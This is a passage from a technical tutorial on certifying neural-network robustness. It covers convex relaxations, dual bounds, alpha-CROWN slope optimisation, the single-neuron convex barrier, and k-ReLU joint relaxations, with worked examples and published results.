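*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) showed that the dual of the triangle program has the form of a network that runs backwards. It starts with the coefficients of the output and multiplies them by the transposed weight matrices, as in the backward pass of ordinary training. It sets the value to zero at a ReLU that is always inactive and leaves it unchanged at one that is always active. At an unstable ReLU, it multiplies positive values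 by u/(u − l) and negative values by a free number α between 0 and 1.

Minimising −y gives an upper bound on y in the example network. The backward pass starts with 1 at the output, and the last weight matrix turns this into (1, 2) at the two ReLUs. Both values are positive, so the pass multiplies them by ½, giving (½, 1). The transposed first matrix then gives (1.5, −0.5) at the inputs. The dual objective subtracts the input radius times the sum of the absolute values of these two numbers, which is 2. It also adds l times each positive value at an unstable ReLU, which contributes −2 × (½ + 1) = −3. The total is −5, so −y ≥ −5 and y ≤ 5. The constant 3 and the coefficients 1.5 and −0.5 are the same as in the back-substitution. The slope of the lower line is α.

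Wong and Kolter fixed α at u/(u − l) instead of optimising it. This choice makes the backward pass linear and, as Salman and colleagues show, gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin. CROWN's slopes are another feasible choice in the same dual. Because the bound is computed from the weights using ordinary network operations, Wong and Kolter could also train networks to improve it. They trained a convolutional MNIST classifier that provably misclassifies fewer than 5.8% of the test images when each pixel can change by up to 0.1.

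### Optimising the slopes

Duality also shows that, if the pre-activation bounds stay fixed, the best possible slopes give exactly the bound of the triangle program. Salman and colleagues prove that no method in this family can give a tighter bound than the triangle program with the tightest pre-activation bounds. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, search for good slopes by gradient steps, a method now called α-CROWN. For a lower bound, the method maximises over the slopes α the minimum over x of the linear function that back-substitution produces. (Their formula mistakenly swaps the outer minimum and maximum.) After each step, the method clips any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint.

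In the example network, the lower bound to maximise is −2·max(α₁, 2α₂). At CROWN's slopes, α₁ = α₂ = 1, only α₂ affects the bound. With a step size of 0.1, the first step lowers α₂ to 0.6 and improves the bound from −4 to −2.4. The second step lowers α₂ to 0.2 and improves the bound to −2, after which α₁ limits it. After eight steps both slopes are 0 and the lower bound is exact. The upper bound stays at 5 because it depends only on the upper lines, which the method doesn't change.

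This procedure suits graphics processors (GPUs) because back-substitution consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can run for many bounds at once. Standard machine-learning software computes the gradients automatically. Solvers for linear programs are much harder to parallelise, and Xu and colleagues estimate that their bounding step can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program. Gradient descent may miss the best slopes, but it can stop after any number of steps because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound.

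α-CROWN can even beat a linear program, if the program uses pre-activation bounds from an earlier, cruder calculation. The program has to treat l and u as constants, because making them variables would make the problem nonlinear. α-CROWN computes them by back-substitution too, so better slopes in early layers also tighten the triangles in later ones. Suppose the example network continued with ReLU(y + 0.5). With CROWN's starting slopes, the lower bound on this pre-activation is −3.5, so the ReLU looks unstable. After optimisation the lower bound is 0.5, and the ReLU is known to be stable. A linear program built from the starting bounds would keep the triangle, which allows an output of about 2.4 when the pre-activation is 0.5.

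This advantage disappears if the linear program uses equally tight pre-activation bounds. In an illustration by Xu and colleagues, optimised slopes soon gave tighter bounds than the original linear program, but a new program built from the optimised pre-activation bounds was slightly tighter still. α-CROWN became the basis of α,β-CROWN, which won the neural-network verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

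### Other activation functions

Many newer networks replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU or Swish. Back-substitution still works if each neuron has an upper and a lower line, but finding good lines for a new function has taken expert effort. Kern and colleagues automate this with a method called SLiR. For an activation function f and any slope m, the smallest offset that puts the line mx + b above f on [l, u] is

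b = max over x in [l, u] of f(x) − mx.

Taking the minimum instead gives a lower line. For a ReLU and a slope between 0 and 1, the minimum is 0, which gives the familiar bound h ≥ αa. Every slope therefore has an offset that makes the line sound, so gradient steps can change the slope freely.

The maximum is easy to compute for functions like sigmoid and tanh, because it occurs either at an end of the interval or at a point where the derivative of f equals m. For functions without a convenient formula for these points, SLiR first encloses f between two piecewise linear functions. A bound on how steep f can be is enough to guarantee that they enclose it. SLiR builds this enclosure once, before the gradient steps, and then uses it to compute each offset.

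Kern and colleagues tested 100 images per network, skipping those that the network misclassified. The table shows how many images each method certified for the MNIST networks, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. The second column counts the images for which an attack found no counterexample, which is an upper limit on how many any method could certify. "Best earlier method" is the highest result among α-CROWN and three tools for general activation functions.

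| Activation | Attack failed | α-CROWN | Best earlier method | SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 70 | 73 | 75 |
| Swish | 86 | 47 | 76 | 76 |
| Mish | 92 | 6 | 28 | 66 |
| LiSHT | 95 | 9 | 11 | 86 |
| AtanSq | 88 | 3 | 16 | 25 |
| LogLog | 85 | numerical error | 24 | 32 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 7.8 times as many verified properties comes from LiSHT, where SLiR certified 86 images and the best earlier method certified 11. α-CROWN does badly on Mish because it has no special lines for that function and splits it into many elementary operations, each with its own relaxation. It has special lines for GELU, where the difference is only five images. On the CIFAR-10 networks, SLiR beat the best earlier method by at most two images, and for Swish it certified one fewer.

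Optimising the slopes helped some functions much more than others. On MNIST, it raised the number of images SLiR certified from 23 to 32 for LogLog and from 72 to 75 for GELU, but added none for Swish. Optimisation also took most of the running time. On the GELU network, SLiR needed 647 seconds without it and 5,794 seconds with it, while α-CROWN needed 3,488 seconds with it. On two larger MNIST networks with sigmoid and tanh, for which α-CROWN has special bounding lines, the exact version of SLiR certified 33 and 21 images after optimisation, against 33 and 20 for α-CROWN.

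## The single-neuron convex barrier

On the example network, the linear program, back-substitution and the dual calculation all give an upper bound of 5, although the true maximum is 4. Better slopes don't lower this bound, and the pre-activation bounds it uses are already exact. Salman and colleagues proved that no verifier in a large family, which includes all three methods, can give a tighter bound than the linear program that replaces every ReLU with its triangle and uses the tightest pre-activation bounds that such programs can compute. The bound from this linear program is the single-neuron convex barrier.

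### The family of methods

The exact output-range problem has affine equations between layers, which are easy to handle, and one equation h = σ(a) for each neuron, where σ is the activation function. Salman and colleagues keep the affine equations and relax each of the others to

p(a) ≤ h ≤ q(a),

where p is a convex function that lies below σ on the interval [l, u], and q is a concave function that lies above it. The relaxed problem is convex, and its minimum is a sound lower bound on the true minimum.

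The methods in the family differ mainly in their choice of p and q. The tightest choice is the largest convex function below σ and the smallest concave function above it. For a ReLU, these two functions enclose the triangle. The framework also covers sigmoid, tanh, step functions, and max pooling with disjoint windows, in which each neuron outputs the largest value in its own group of inputs.

This choice is optimal for each neuron separately, but not for the network as a whole. Maximizing over the convex hull of all joint values of the example network's inputs, pre-activations and outputs would give the exact maximum, 4. The triangle program gives 5 because combining the hulls of the separate ReLUs produces a larger set than this joint hull.

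### Two theorems about duality

Salman and colleagues first prove that the best dual bound equals the minimum of the relaxed problem. This is always true for a linear program, but the bound can be lower than the minimum when the constraints are curved. They assume that p and q have finite Lipschitz constants on [l, u], which means that their slopes stay bounded, as they always do for straight lines.

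The usual textbook proof of such a result needs a point that satisfies every inequality strictly, and relaxed networks can lack one. Suppose a neuron has zero weights and a bias of −1, but a crude calculation has bounded its pre-activation by [−1, 1]. The pre-activation is always −1, where the triangle has no height, so h must be 0. Similar cases arise in branch-and-bound when a split fixes the sign of a pre-activation. Salman and colleagues avoid the problem by showing that a small change in the constraints can lower the minimum only by a proportionally small amount.

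This theorem shows that solving the dual of a relaxed problem, as Wong and Kolter do, cannot give a tighter bound than solving the relaxed problem itself. In 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues instead took the dual of the original problem, which keeps the true ReLUs rather than relaxing them to triangles. The second theorem proves that this gives exactly the same bound as the triangle program, provided that no two neurons in an activation layer share a pre-activation, a condition that ReLU layers always meet.

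### Why duality does not help

The example network shows the reason. A dual replaces each equation with a penalty for violating it. Instead of requiring a₁ = x₁ + x₂, it allows any a₁ in [−2, 2] and charges μ₁ for each unit by which a₁ exceeds x₁ + x₂. With a second weight μ₂ for the other neuron, the resulting upper bound on y is the sum of three separate maxima:

max over a₁ of [ReLU(a₁) − μ₁a₁]

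 + max over a₂ of [2ReLU(a₂) − μ₂a₂]

 + max over x of [μ₁(x₁ + x₂) + μ₂(x₁ − x₂)].

When the network is actually run, the penalties cancel, so the sum is at least y for any weights μ. With μ₁ = ½ and μ₂ = 1, the three maxima are 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 5. No other weights μ give a smaller sum.

The calculation used the true ReLU. Each of the first two terms is the maximum of a linear function of a neuron's pre-activation and output over the ReLU's graph. A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, so replacing the graph with the triangle does not change the result.

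The dual also shows where the extra 1 comes from. With μ₁ = ½, the first term equals |a₁|/2, which is largest at both a₁ = −2 and a₁ = 2. The corresponding points on the ReLU's graph, (−2, 0) and (2, 2), have midpoint (0, 1), the false point at which the triangle program reaches 5. The dual cannot rule out this mixture because only a linear penalty links the neuron to the rest of the network, and the penalties at the two points cancel when averaged.

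### Measuring the barrier

In 2019, Salman and colleagues measured how far the barrier lies from the true answer on real classifiers, a distance the theorems leave open. Their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. Their method LP-ALL reaches the barrier because it solves the triangle program exactly, first for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron and then for the differences between logits. They compared it with LP-GREEDY, the fast dual calculation of Wong and Kolter.

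One experiment bounded the robust error, the share of test images that a classifier gets wrong for at least one input in the surrounding box. Any image that a method fails to certify counts towards its upper bound. For comparison, the researchers used mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which can compute exact answers, with a time limit of one hour. Where time ran out, MILP gave only a range. The table shows results on MNIST for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. "Adversarial" training uses images altered by an attack, and "relaxation" training minimises Wong and Kolter's bound on the loss.

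| Training | Radius | Robust error from MILP | LP-ALL upper bound | LP-GREEDY upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Relaxation | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Relaxation | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the adversarially trained network at radius 0.1, solving every linear program exactly lowers the upper bound on robust error by about 10 percentage points. The bound is still at least 27 points above the true robust error, because MILP proved that at least 65.63% of the test images are robust, while LP-ALL certified only 38.41%. No method in the family can certify the images that LP-ALL misses, however well it chooses its slopes.

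The other experiment bounded the largest radius within which no adversarial example exists. The researchers ran a binary search with LP-ALL to find the largest radius it could certify, and used an attack to find an upper bound. On MNIST, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times.

These ratios are weaker evidence than the robust errors. They come from only ten images per dataset, because LP-ALL takes so much computation. The attack may also miss adversarial examples at smaller radii, in which case it accounts for part of the gap. The search for LP-ALL's radius stopped at a tolerance of 5% of the LP-GREEDY radius, so it could miss small improvements. The MILP results don't depend on any of this and also show a large gap.

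### What training can change

For the network trained with the relaxation, the bound at radius 0.1 is 17.24%, less than three points above the exact value of 14.45%. The barrier therefore depends heavily on the network, and a developer who controls the training can make it matter much less.

This does not necessarily make the network less robust. The relaxation-trained network's exact error is 14.45%, while the adversarially trained network's is at least 16.25%. The relaxation-trained network has a slightly higher error on unaltered images, 4.09% against 3.33%, and this error rises quickly at larger radii. At radius 0.3, the network misclassifies 39.22% of unaltered images, so its almost exact bound has little practical value.

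The results on CIFAR-10 are more mixed. For one of the four convolutional networks tested, the average radius certified by LP-ALL was about 0.028 after adversarial training and 0.078 after relaxation training. But the radius found by the attack increased even more, from 0.038 to 0.157, and the median share of the attack's radius that LP-ALL left uncertified rose from 25% to 43%. Relaxation training therefore made this network easier to certify at a given radius but did not make the relaxation tighter relative to the attack. Among the other three networks, the uncertified share rose for one and fell for two.

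Ordinary training does not seem to cause the looseness, since networks with random weights have it too. Across ten such networks, LP-ALL's median shortfall from the attack's radius was between 41% and 75%. Training has to target tight bounds deliberately to produce them. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) does this for networks that stand in for a complicated function inside an optimisation problem. It adds penalties based on interval bounds to the training loss, because loose pre-activation bounds weaken the relaxation that the optimiser later solves.

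Salman and colleagues conclude that the barrier is not necessarily a problem for certified training, where even the looser interval bounds work well. The barrier matters more for verifying a network that is already trained, especially one trained without verification in mind.

### The maximum of two numbers

Retraining a network usually changes the function it computes. Rewriting the network can preserve the function and still give very different bounds. But Baader and colleagues proved that, even for a function as simple as max(x₁, x₂), no rewrite makes the single-neuron bounds exact.

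The natural network for this function is

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Finding its exact range on a box is trivial. The maximum never decreases when an input increases, so on [0, 1]² one only has to evaluate it at (0, 0) and (1, 1), which gives [0, 1]. The triangle relaxation does worse. The pre-activation a = x₁ − x₂ ranges over [−1, 1], so the upper line is h ≤ ½(a + 1), and

x₂ + h ≤ x₂ + ½(x₁ − x₂ + 1) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + 1).

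At (1, 1) the right-hand side is 1.5. The lower bound, 0, is exact. Interval propagation gives [0, 2], because it adds the separate ranges of x₂ and the ReLU.

The upper bound is loose at a = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the triangle allows ½. The point (0, ½) is halfway between (−1, 0) and (1, 1) on the ReLU's graph. But a equals 1 only when x₂ = 0, and the bound of 1.5 needs x₂ = 1. The triangle describes only how h depends on a, so it can't exclude h = ½ with x₂ = 1. Mao and colleagues show that a relaxation that also uses x₁ and x₂ gives the exact bound. k-ReLU, which groups unstable ReLUs, still gives 1.5 because this network has only one.

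Baader and colleagues call an analysis precise for a network if it returns the exact output range on every box in the input domain. They prove that triangle analysis is not precise for any finite ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂). Since the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU based on its pre-activation alone, no other relaxation of this kind can be precise for such a network.

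The condition "on every box" is essential. For one chosen box, a simple rewriting is enough. On [0, 1]², the network

1 − ReLU(1 − x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂))

also computes the maximum, and its triangle bounds are exactly [0, 1], because the outer ReLU cuts off everything above 1. But on the smaller box [0, 0.5]² the outer ReLU is always active and cuts off nothing. The upper bound there is 0.75, although the true maximum is 0.5. One could lower the cut-off to 0.5, but the new network would no longer compute the maximum on the larger box, and it would still fail on smaller ones.

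### Why no encoding works

The proof shows that near a suitable point, any network that computes the maximum is at least as hard to analyse as the natural one. A finite ReLU network divides its input domain into finitely many regions on which it is affine, so the region boundaries cross the diagonal x₁ = x₂ at only finitely many points. The proof chooses any other point on the diagonal. Around this point there is a small box in which every ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on the diagonal. As the box shrinks, the computed pre-activation bounds approach the exact ones, so on a small enough box they are tight enough to prove that the stable ReLUs are stable. The proof then shifts and rescales the inputs so that the chosen point becomes the origin.

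Write z = x₁ − x₂. Inside this box, the unstable ReLUs of the first layer all have pre-activations that are multiples of z. Any weighted sum of them bends only at z = 0, so it equals γz + αReLU(z) for some numbers γ and α. For example,

ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = −z + 2ReLU(z).

Baader and colleagues prove that this replacement never makes the triangle analysis looser. The hull of a sum can be smaller than the sum of the hulls, but the two are equal for convex functions of one variable. The form with a single ReLU therefore gives the exact hull, and no convex relaxation can be tighter.

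The next layer may apply another ReLU to such an expression. The result, ReLU(γz + αReLU(z)), is again a piecewise linear function that bends only at zero, so it has the same form with new values of γ and α. Repeating this removes one layer at a time. What remains is a network with a single ReLU,

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + αReLU(x₁ − x₂),

whose triangle analysis is at least as tight as that of the original network.

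Only one choice of these numbers computes the maximum. At the origin the output must be 0, so b = 0. Where x₁ < x₂, the ReLU is inactive and the output must be x₂, so w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. Where x₁ > x₂, the output must be x₁, so α = 1. This is the natural network, whose upper bound is too high. The upper bound of the original network is at least as high, so the original network cannot be precise.

The same calculation shows that, on a square box with side s whose diagonal lies on x₁ = x₂, the natural network's upper bound is too high by s/2. This error goes to zero as the box shrinks, but it is always half the width of the true output range.

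### Which functions have exact bounds

The same paper examines which continuous piecewise linear functions have a network with precise bounds under each relaxation. In the table, "yes" means every function in the class has such a network, "no" means at least one does not, and "open" means Baader and colleagues did not settle the case.

| Inputs | Relaxation | All | Monotone | Convex | Monotone and convex |
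|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Intervals | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| One | Linear bounds with lower slope fixed at 0 or at 1 | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One | Triangle | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One | Joint relaxation of a whole layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two or more | Triangle | No | No | No | No |

The last row follows from the theorem about the maximum, which is both monotone and convex. With one input, by contrast, the bounds are exact for any convex piecewise linear function. Such a function is the sum of an affine function and one ReLU per bend, with positive weights. The triangle relaxation gives the hull of each term, and by the rule about adding hulls, the sum of these hulls is the hull of the whole function.

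The triangle is precise for more networks than linear bounds are, an advantage the table does not show. Each ReLU in such a sum can open to the left or to the right of its bend if the affine part is adjusted. With n bends this gives 2ⁿ networks for the same function, and the triangle is precise for all of them. If the lower slope is fixed at 0, only one arrangement without a separate linear term is precise. For example, |x| equals both ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and −x + 2ReLU(x). On [−1, 1], lower lines of slope 0 give the exact minimum of 0 for the first expression but −1 for the second. The triangle also uses the bound h ≥ x, so it gives 0 for both.

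Baader and colleagues suggest that training with tighter relaxations could produce better networks, if researchers can overcome the optimisation problems it causes. For networks with several inputs, they expect that even the triangle relaxation may be too restrictive, and that training may need joint or non-convex methods.

These results concern exact bounds. The approximation theorem for intervals still applies to max(x₁, x₂), and the triangle relaxation gives bounds at least as tight as intervals do on the same network. But the known constructions need networks whose width grows without limit as the tolerance shrinks, and Baader and colleagues note that interval methods fail on realistic networks. The impossibility theorem therefore shows that rewriting a network cannot remove the barrier completely, but it doesn't rule out useful certificates.

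### Where the precision goes

Salman and colleagues name three sources of looseness. One is that each triangle depends on an interval for its own pre-activation, so the relaxation treats the pre-activations of a layer as if they filled a box. In the example network, a₁ and a₂ fill only the diamond |a₁| + |a₂| ≤ 2, so a₂ must be 0 when a₁ is −2 or 2. The triangle program averages these two values of a₁ to get a₁ = 0 with h₁ = 1, then combines this with a₂ = 2. The affine equations keep (a₁, a₂) inside the diamond, but they don't prevent the false value of h₁.

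Computing the pre-activation bounds recursively loosens the relaxation further, because errors in early layers enlarge the triangles in later ones. The radius experiment is consistent with this. For adversarially trained MNIST networks with 100 neurons per layer, LP-ALL's radius was a median of 33% below the attack's with two hidden layers and 64% below with nine.

The remaining error comes from replacing each unstable ReLU with a triangle. Branch-and-bound reduces this error by splitting an unstable ReLU into an active and an inactive case. Each case can still use single-neuron bounds, and the barrier still applies within each case, but the combined result can be tighter than the barrier for the original problem. Ehlers's added constraint, which took the example network's bound below 5, gets past the barrier in a similar way.

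### Methods outside the framework

The theorems do not limit exact verifiers, branch-and-bound, methods that bound a network's local Lipschitz constant, or randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input and gives guarantees that hold only with high probability. Salman and colleagues point out that none of these alternatives is strictly better than convex relaxation, since they make different trade-offs between speed and accuracy.

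Semidefinite relaxations are also outside the single-neuron barrier, although they are convex. They write each ReLU as a quadratic constraint and optimise over matrices that can represent products of different neurons' values. This can capture dependence between neurons in the same layer, but when each layer has only one neuron, the triangle relaxation can be tighter than the basic semidefinite relaxation.

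*SDP-CROWN* (2025) uses semidefinite relaxation for inputs in a Euclidean ball. Ordinary bound propagation instead relaxes the ReLUs over the box around the ball. In n dimensions, a linear function can vary up to √n times as much over this box as over the ball, and *SDP-CROWN* can tighten the relaxation of a layer by up to that factor. *(DNN)²* (2026) adds constraints to the semidefinite relaxation and reports matching the exact MILP answer in 95% of its verification instances.

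Joint relaxations account for the dependence between neurons more directly by adding inequalities that involve several ReLUs at once. They can overcome the single-neuron barrier, although Mao and colleagues proved that they also have limits. Applying them to every neuron takes a lot of computation. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) reduces this computation by generating joint bounds for only a small subset of neurons, chosen with branch-and-bound heuristics that are already used to find where single-neuron bounds are too loose.

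## The k-ReLU joint relaxation

The triangle program overestimates the example network's maximum because it relaxes the two ReLUs separately. Singh and colleagues proposed k-ReLU, which computes one convex hull for k ReLUs in the same layer. The resulting inequalities contain the pre-activations and outputs of all k ReLUs, so they can exclude combinations of values that no input produces. A larger k gives tighter bounds but takes much more computation.

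### Building the relaxation for one layer

Suppose a method such as DeepPoly has already produced linear constraints on everything up to the pre-activations of a layer. Let S be the set that these constraints describe. k-ReLU then handles the layer's ReLUs in five steps:

1. Divide the unstable ReLUs into groups of k.
2. For each group, compute upper bounds on sums of its pre-activations in which every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1. These bounds define a polytope P that contains all the values the group's pre-activations can take.
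3. Cut P into pieces according to the signs of the pre-activations, which gives at most 2ᵏ pieces. Within a piece each ReLU is either active (h = a) or inactive (h = 0), so the piece extends to a polytope in 2k variables, the k pre-activations and the k outputs.
4. Compute the convex hull of all the group's pieces.
5. Add the inequalities that describe each group's hull to the constraints of S.

The relaxation is sound because every allowed input gives the group some pattern of signs, so the group's values lie in one of the pieces and therefore in the hull.

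With k = 1, P is the interval [l, u], the two pieces are the two arms of the ReLU's graph, and their hull is the triangle. Singh and colleagues therefore call the triangle relaxation 1-ReLU. A single group containing every unstable ReLU in the layer, with P as tight as S allows, would give the best convex relaxation of the layer, but 300 unstable ReLUs would have up to 2³⁰⁰ pieces. Splitting them into 100 groups of three reduces this to at most 800 pieces in total, though the hulls then don't capture dependence between ReLUs in different groups.

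Step 2 involves 3ᵏ − 1 sums, since each of the k coefficients has three possible values and the sum with only zeros is useless. For k = 2 there are eight. Bounding four of them gives the upper and lower bounds on a₁ and a₂, and the other four are a₁ + a₂, a₁ − a₂ and their negatives. For k = 3 there are 26. Roth (2021) points out in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* that bounding these sums is like adding a neuron to the layer for each sum. Any method that bounds pre-activations can therefore bound the sums too.

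The choice of that method affects how tight the bound is. In the example network, back-substitution gives a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. Adding the separate upper bounds on a₁ and a₂ gives 4, which excludes no part of their box.

### The joint constraint in the example network

Back-substitution bounds all four sums exactly:

a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2,  −a₁ − a₂ = −2x₁ ≤ 2,

a₁ − a₂ = 2x₂ ≤ 2,  a₂ − a₁ = −2x₂ ≤ 2.

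Together they are equivalent to |a₁| + |a₂| ≤ 2, so P is the diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). (Singh and colleagues print −2 instead of 2 on the right-hand side of one of these inequalities, a misprint.)

The signs of a₁ and a₂ cut the diamond into four triangles that meet at the origin. With the ReLU outputs added, the corners of these triangles become five points (a₁, a₂, h₁, h₂):

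(0, 0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0, 2), (−2, 0, 0, 0), (0, −2, 0, 0).

The hull of these points is a simplex, the four-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron. It has five faces, and so five inequalities describe it completely:

h₁ ≥ 0,  h₁ ≥ a₁,  h₂ ≥ 0,  h₂ ≥ a₂,

2h₁ + 2h₂ − a₁ − a₂ ≤ 2.

The inequalities in the upper row are the lower edges of the two triangles. The joint constraint below them is new. It comes from the identity

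2·ReLU(a) − a = |a|,

which holds because the left-hand side is 2a − a = a when a is positive and 0 − a = −a when a is negative. When h₁ and h₂ are the true ReLU outputs, the left-hand side of the joint constraint therefore equals |a₁| + |a₂|, which never exceeds 2.

To bound y, replace a₁ + a₂ with 2x₁. The joint constraint becomes h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁, which is at most 2. Since h₁ ≥ 0,

y = h₁ + 2h₂ = 2(h₁ + h₂) − h₁ ≤ 4.

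This is the exact maximum, so 2-ReLU proves the property that every single-neuron relaxation fails to prove. The joint constraint also helps in later layers. For example, a later neuron ReLU(y − 4.5) can now be proved inactive, whereas the triangle program had to relax it.

The triangle program reached 5 at a₁ = 0, a₂ = 2, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2. There the left-hand side of the joint constraint is 2 + 4 − 0 − 2 = 4, so the constraint excludes the point. To see how it does so in general, note that h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ a₂ together imply 2h₂ − a₂ ≥ |a₂|. Substituting this into the joint constraint gives

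h₁ ≤ ½a₁ + 1 − ½|a₂|.

This is the upper line of the first ReLU's triangle, lowered by ½|a₂|. When a₂ = 2, the line drops by 1, which excludes the false value h₁ = 1. The joint constraint implies the upper lines of both separate triangles, so they are redundant in the program.

This doesn't happen for every polytope. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) derives the same joint constraint for a diamond with one corner cut off so that a₂ is at most 1.2. For that polytope, the second ReLU's own upper line is still necessary.

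### When the joint hull is tighter

k-ReLU improves on the triangles only if the pre-activations in a group depend on each other and the bounds on their sums reflect this. Suppose a₁ and a₂ can take every combination of values in their box. Then the joint graph of the two ReLUs is the product of their separate graphs, and the convex hull of a product is the product of the hulls. The joint hull is therefore just the two triangles side by side. A layer with only one unstable ReLU gains nothing either, which is why k-ReLU fails on the natural network for max(x₁, x₂).

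Singh and colleagues state in Theorem 3.1 that, for k > 1, the k-ReLU relaxation of a layer is strictly smaller than the 1-ReLU relaxation if the polytope P of at least one group is strictly smaller than the box formed by that group's separate intervals.

At each corner of P, the joint hull allows only the true ReLU outputs, because a corner is not a convex combination of other points of P. A triangle is exact only at the two ends of its interval. At the diamond's corner a₁ = 0, a₂ = 2, the joint hull therefore removes the triangle's error for the first ReLU where that error is largest, in the middle of the interval.

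The published proof has a small gap because it compares the hulls before intersecting them with S. If the bounds on the sums are much looser than S, the intersection can remove the difference between the hulls. For example, suppose S requires a₂ = −a₁, with both values in [−1, 1], but the only extra bound in P is a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1.9. P is then smaller than the box, yet the joint hull and the two triangles allow the same outputs on S. With the tight bound, a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0, the joint hull would allow fewer outputs on S than the triangles do.

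A strictly smaller relaxation also does not always tighten a particular bound. In the example network, the triangle program already gives the exact minimum of y, and both relaxations give a maximum of 2 for h₁ alone.

### Two copies of the same ReLU

Mao and colleagues illustrate the difference with an even simpler network, which computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

for x in [−1, 1]. The output is always 0, but a verifier sees two neurons with pre-activations a₁ = x and a₂ = x. The triangle relaxation allows each output to be anything from 0 to ½ when x = 0. It can therefore choose ½ for one and 0 for the other, and it bounds the output by [−0.5, 0.5]. A zonotope gives the same range, because the new variables for the two unstable ReLUs don't cancel.

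2-ReLU bounds both a₁ − a₂ and a₂ − a₁ by 0, so P is the line segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). On this segment the two ReLUs are either both active or both inactive, and either way their outputs are equal. Any convex combination of such points also has h₁ = h₂, so the computed range is exactly [0, 0].

This relies on the sums having the right coefficients. Consider instead

2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x),

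which is also always 0. Here a₂ = 2a₁, and no sum with coefficients −1, 0 and 1 expresses this relation. On [−1, 1] the triangles give [−1, 1], and 2-ReLU with the standard sums gives [−0.5, 1]. The upper bound does not improve at all, because P still contains the points (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Their midpoint has a₁ = a₂ = 0, as the true input x = 0 does, but its outputs are h₁ = ½ and h₂ = 0. Adding upper bounds on 2a₁ − a₂ and a₂ − 2a₁ would give the exact answer.

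Ideally P would be the exact set of values that S allows for the group's pre-activations, but finding this set takes a lot of computation. Singh and colleagues report that coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 gave the best precision in their experiments. Roth notes that it is an open problem whether another arrangement of the same number of sums is optimal.

### Approximating larger groups

Singh and colleagues compute the hull in two conversions with the cdd library. The first finds the corners of each piece from its inequalities, and the second computes the inequalities that describe the hull of all these corners together. Both conversions can take exponential time in the number of variables. Müller and colleagues found that computing the exact hull takes several minutes for a single group of four ReLUs, so they developed faster, approximate hull algorithms.

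Singh and colleagues compute exact hulls only for groups of two or three ReLUs. For a larger group, they choose a smaller size l, apply l-ReLU to every subset of that size, and keep all the resulting constraints. For example, a group of five has ten subsets of three. Each subset requires a hull of at most eight pieces in six dimensions, whereas treating all five ReLUs at once would require a hull of up to 32 pieces in ten dimensions.

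These constraints are tighter than those from separate groups of three, provided that each of those smaller groups lies inside a larger one and the bounds on the sums are at least as tight. They are generally looser than the true hull for the larger group. To see this, take three pre-activations with |a₁| + |a₂| + |a₃| ≤ 2. The identity for |a| gives a joint constraint for all three ReLUs in the same way as for two:

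2(h₁ + h₂ + h₃) − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃) ≤ 2.

When all three pre-activations are 0, the true outputs add up to 0. The relaxations allow the following totals:

| Relaxation | Largest h₁ + h₂ + h₃ at a₁ = a₂ = a₃ = 0 |
|---|---|
| Three separate triangles | 3 |
| All three pairs, with 2-ReLU | 1.5 |
| One group of three, with 3-ReLU | 1 |

The pairwise constraints allow a total of 1.5 because each pair of outputs, such as h₁ and h₂, can sum to at most 1, and every output appears in two pairs. Even 3-ReLU allows a total of 1 because its hull contains the midpoint between the points at a₁ = −2 and a₁ = 2, with the other two pre-activations at 0. No convex relaxation of this layer alone can exclude that midpoint. Mao and colleagues proved that for some deeper networks, such points make the output bounds inexact regardless of group size.

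### From constraints to a verifier

Singh and colleagues combined k-ReLU with DeepPoly in a verifier called kPoly. DeepPoly runs first, using only back-substitution, and computes the pre-activation intervals and the bounds on the sums. If DeepPoly cannot prove the property, kPoly builds a linear program with the k-ReLU constraints and uses a solver to check the property again.

kPoly can also use the linear program earlier, to improve the bounds inside the network. It takes each neuron whose pre-activation can be positive and minimises and maximises this pre-activation subject to the constraints for the earlier layers. The narrower intervals tighten DeepPoly's analysis of every later layer, but the extra linear programs are expensive, so Singh and colleagues did this only for their smaller, fully connected networks.

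kPoly groups ReLUs with large triangles together because a triangle's area measures how much error the separate relaxation can introduce. But the area doesn't measure dependence, and two ReLUs with large triangles gain nothing from being in the same group if their pre-activations vary independently. In a test on 100 images, kPoly certified 35 with this rule and 34 with random groups. Roth lists the best way to form groups as another open problem.

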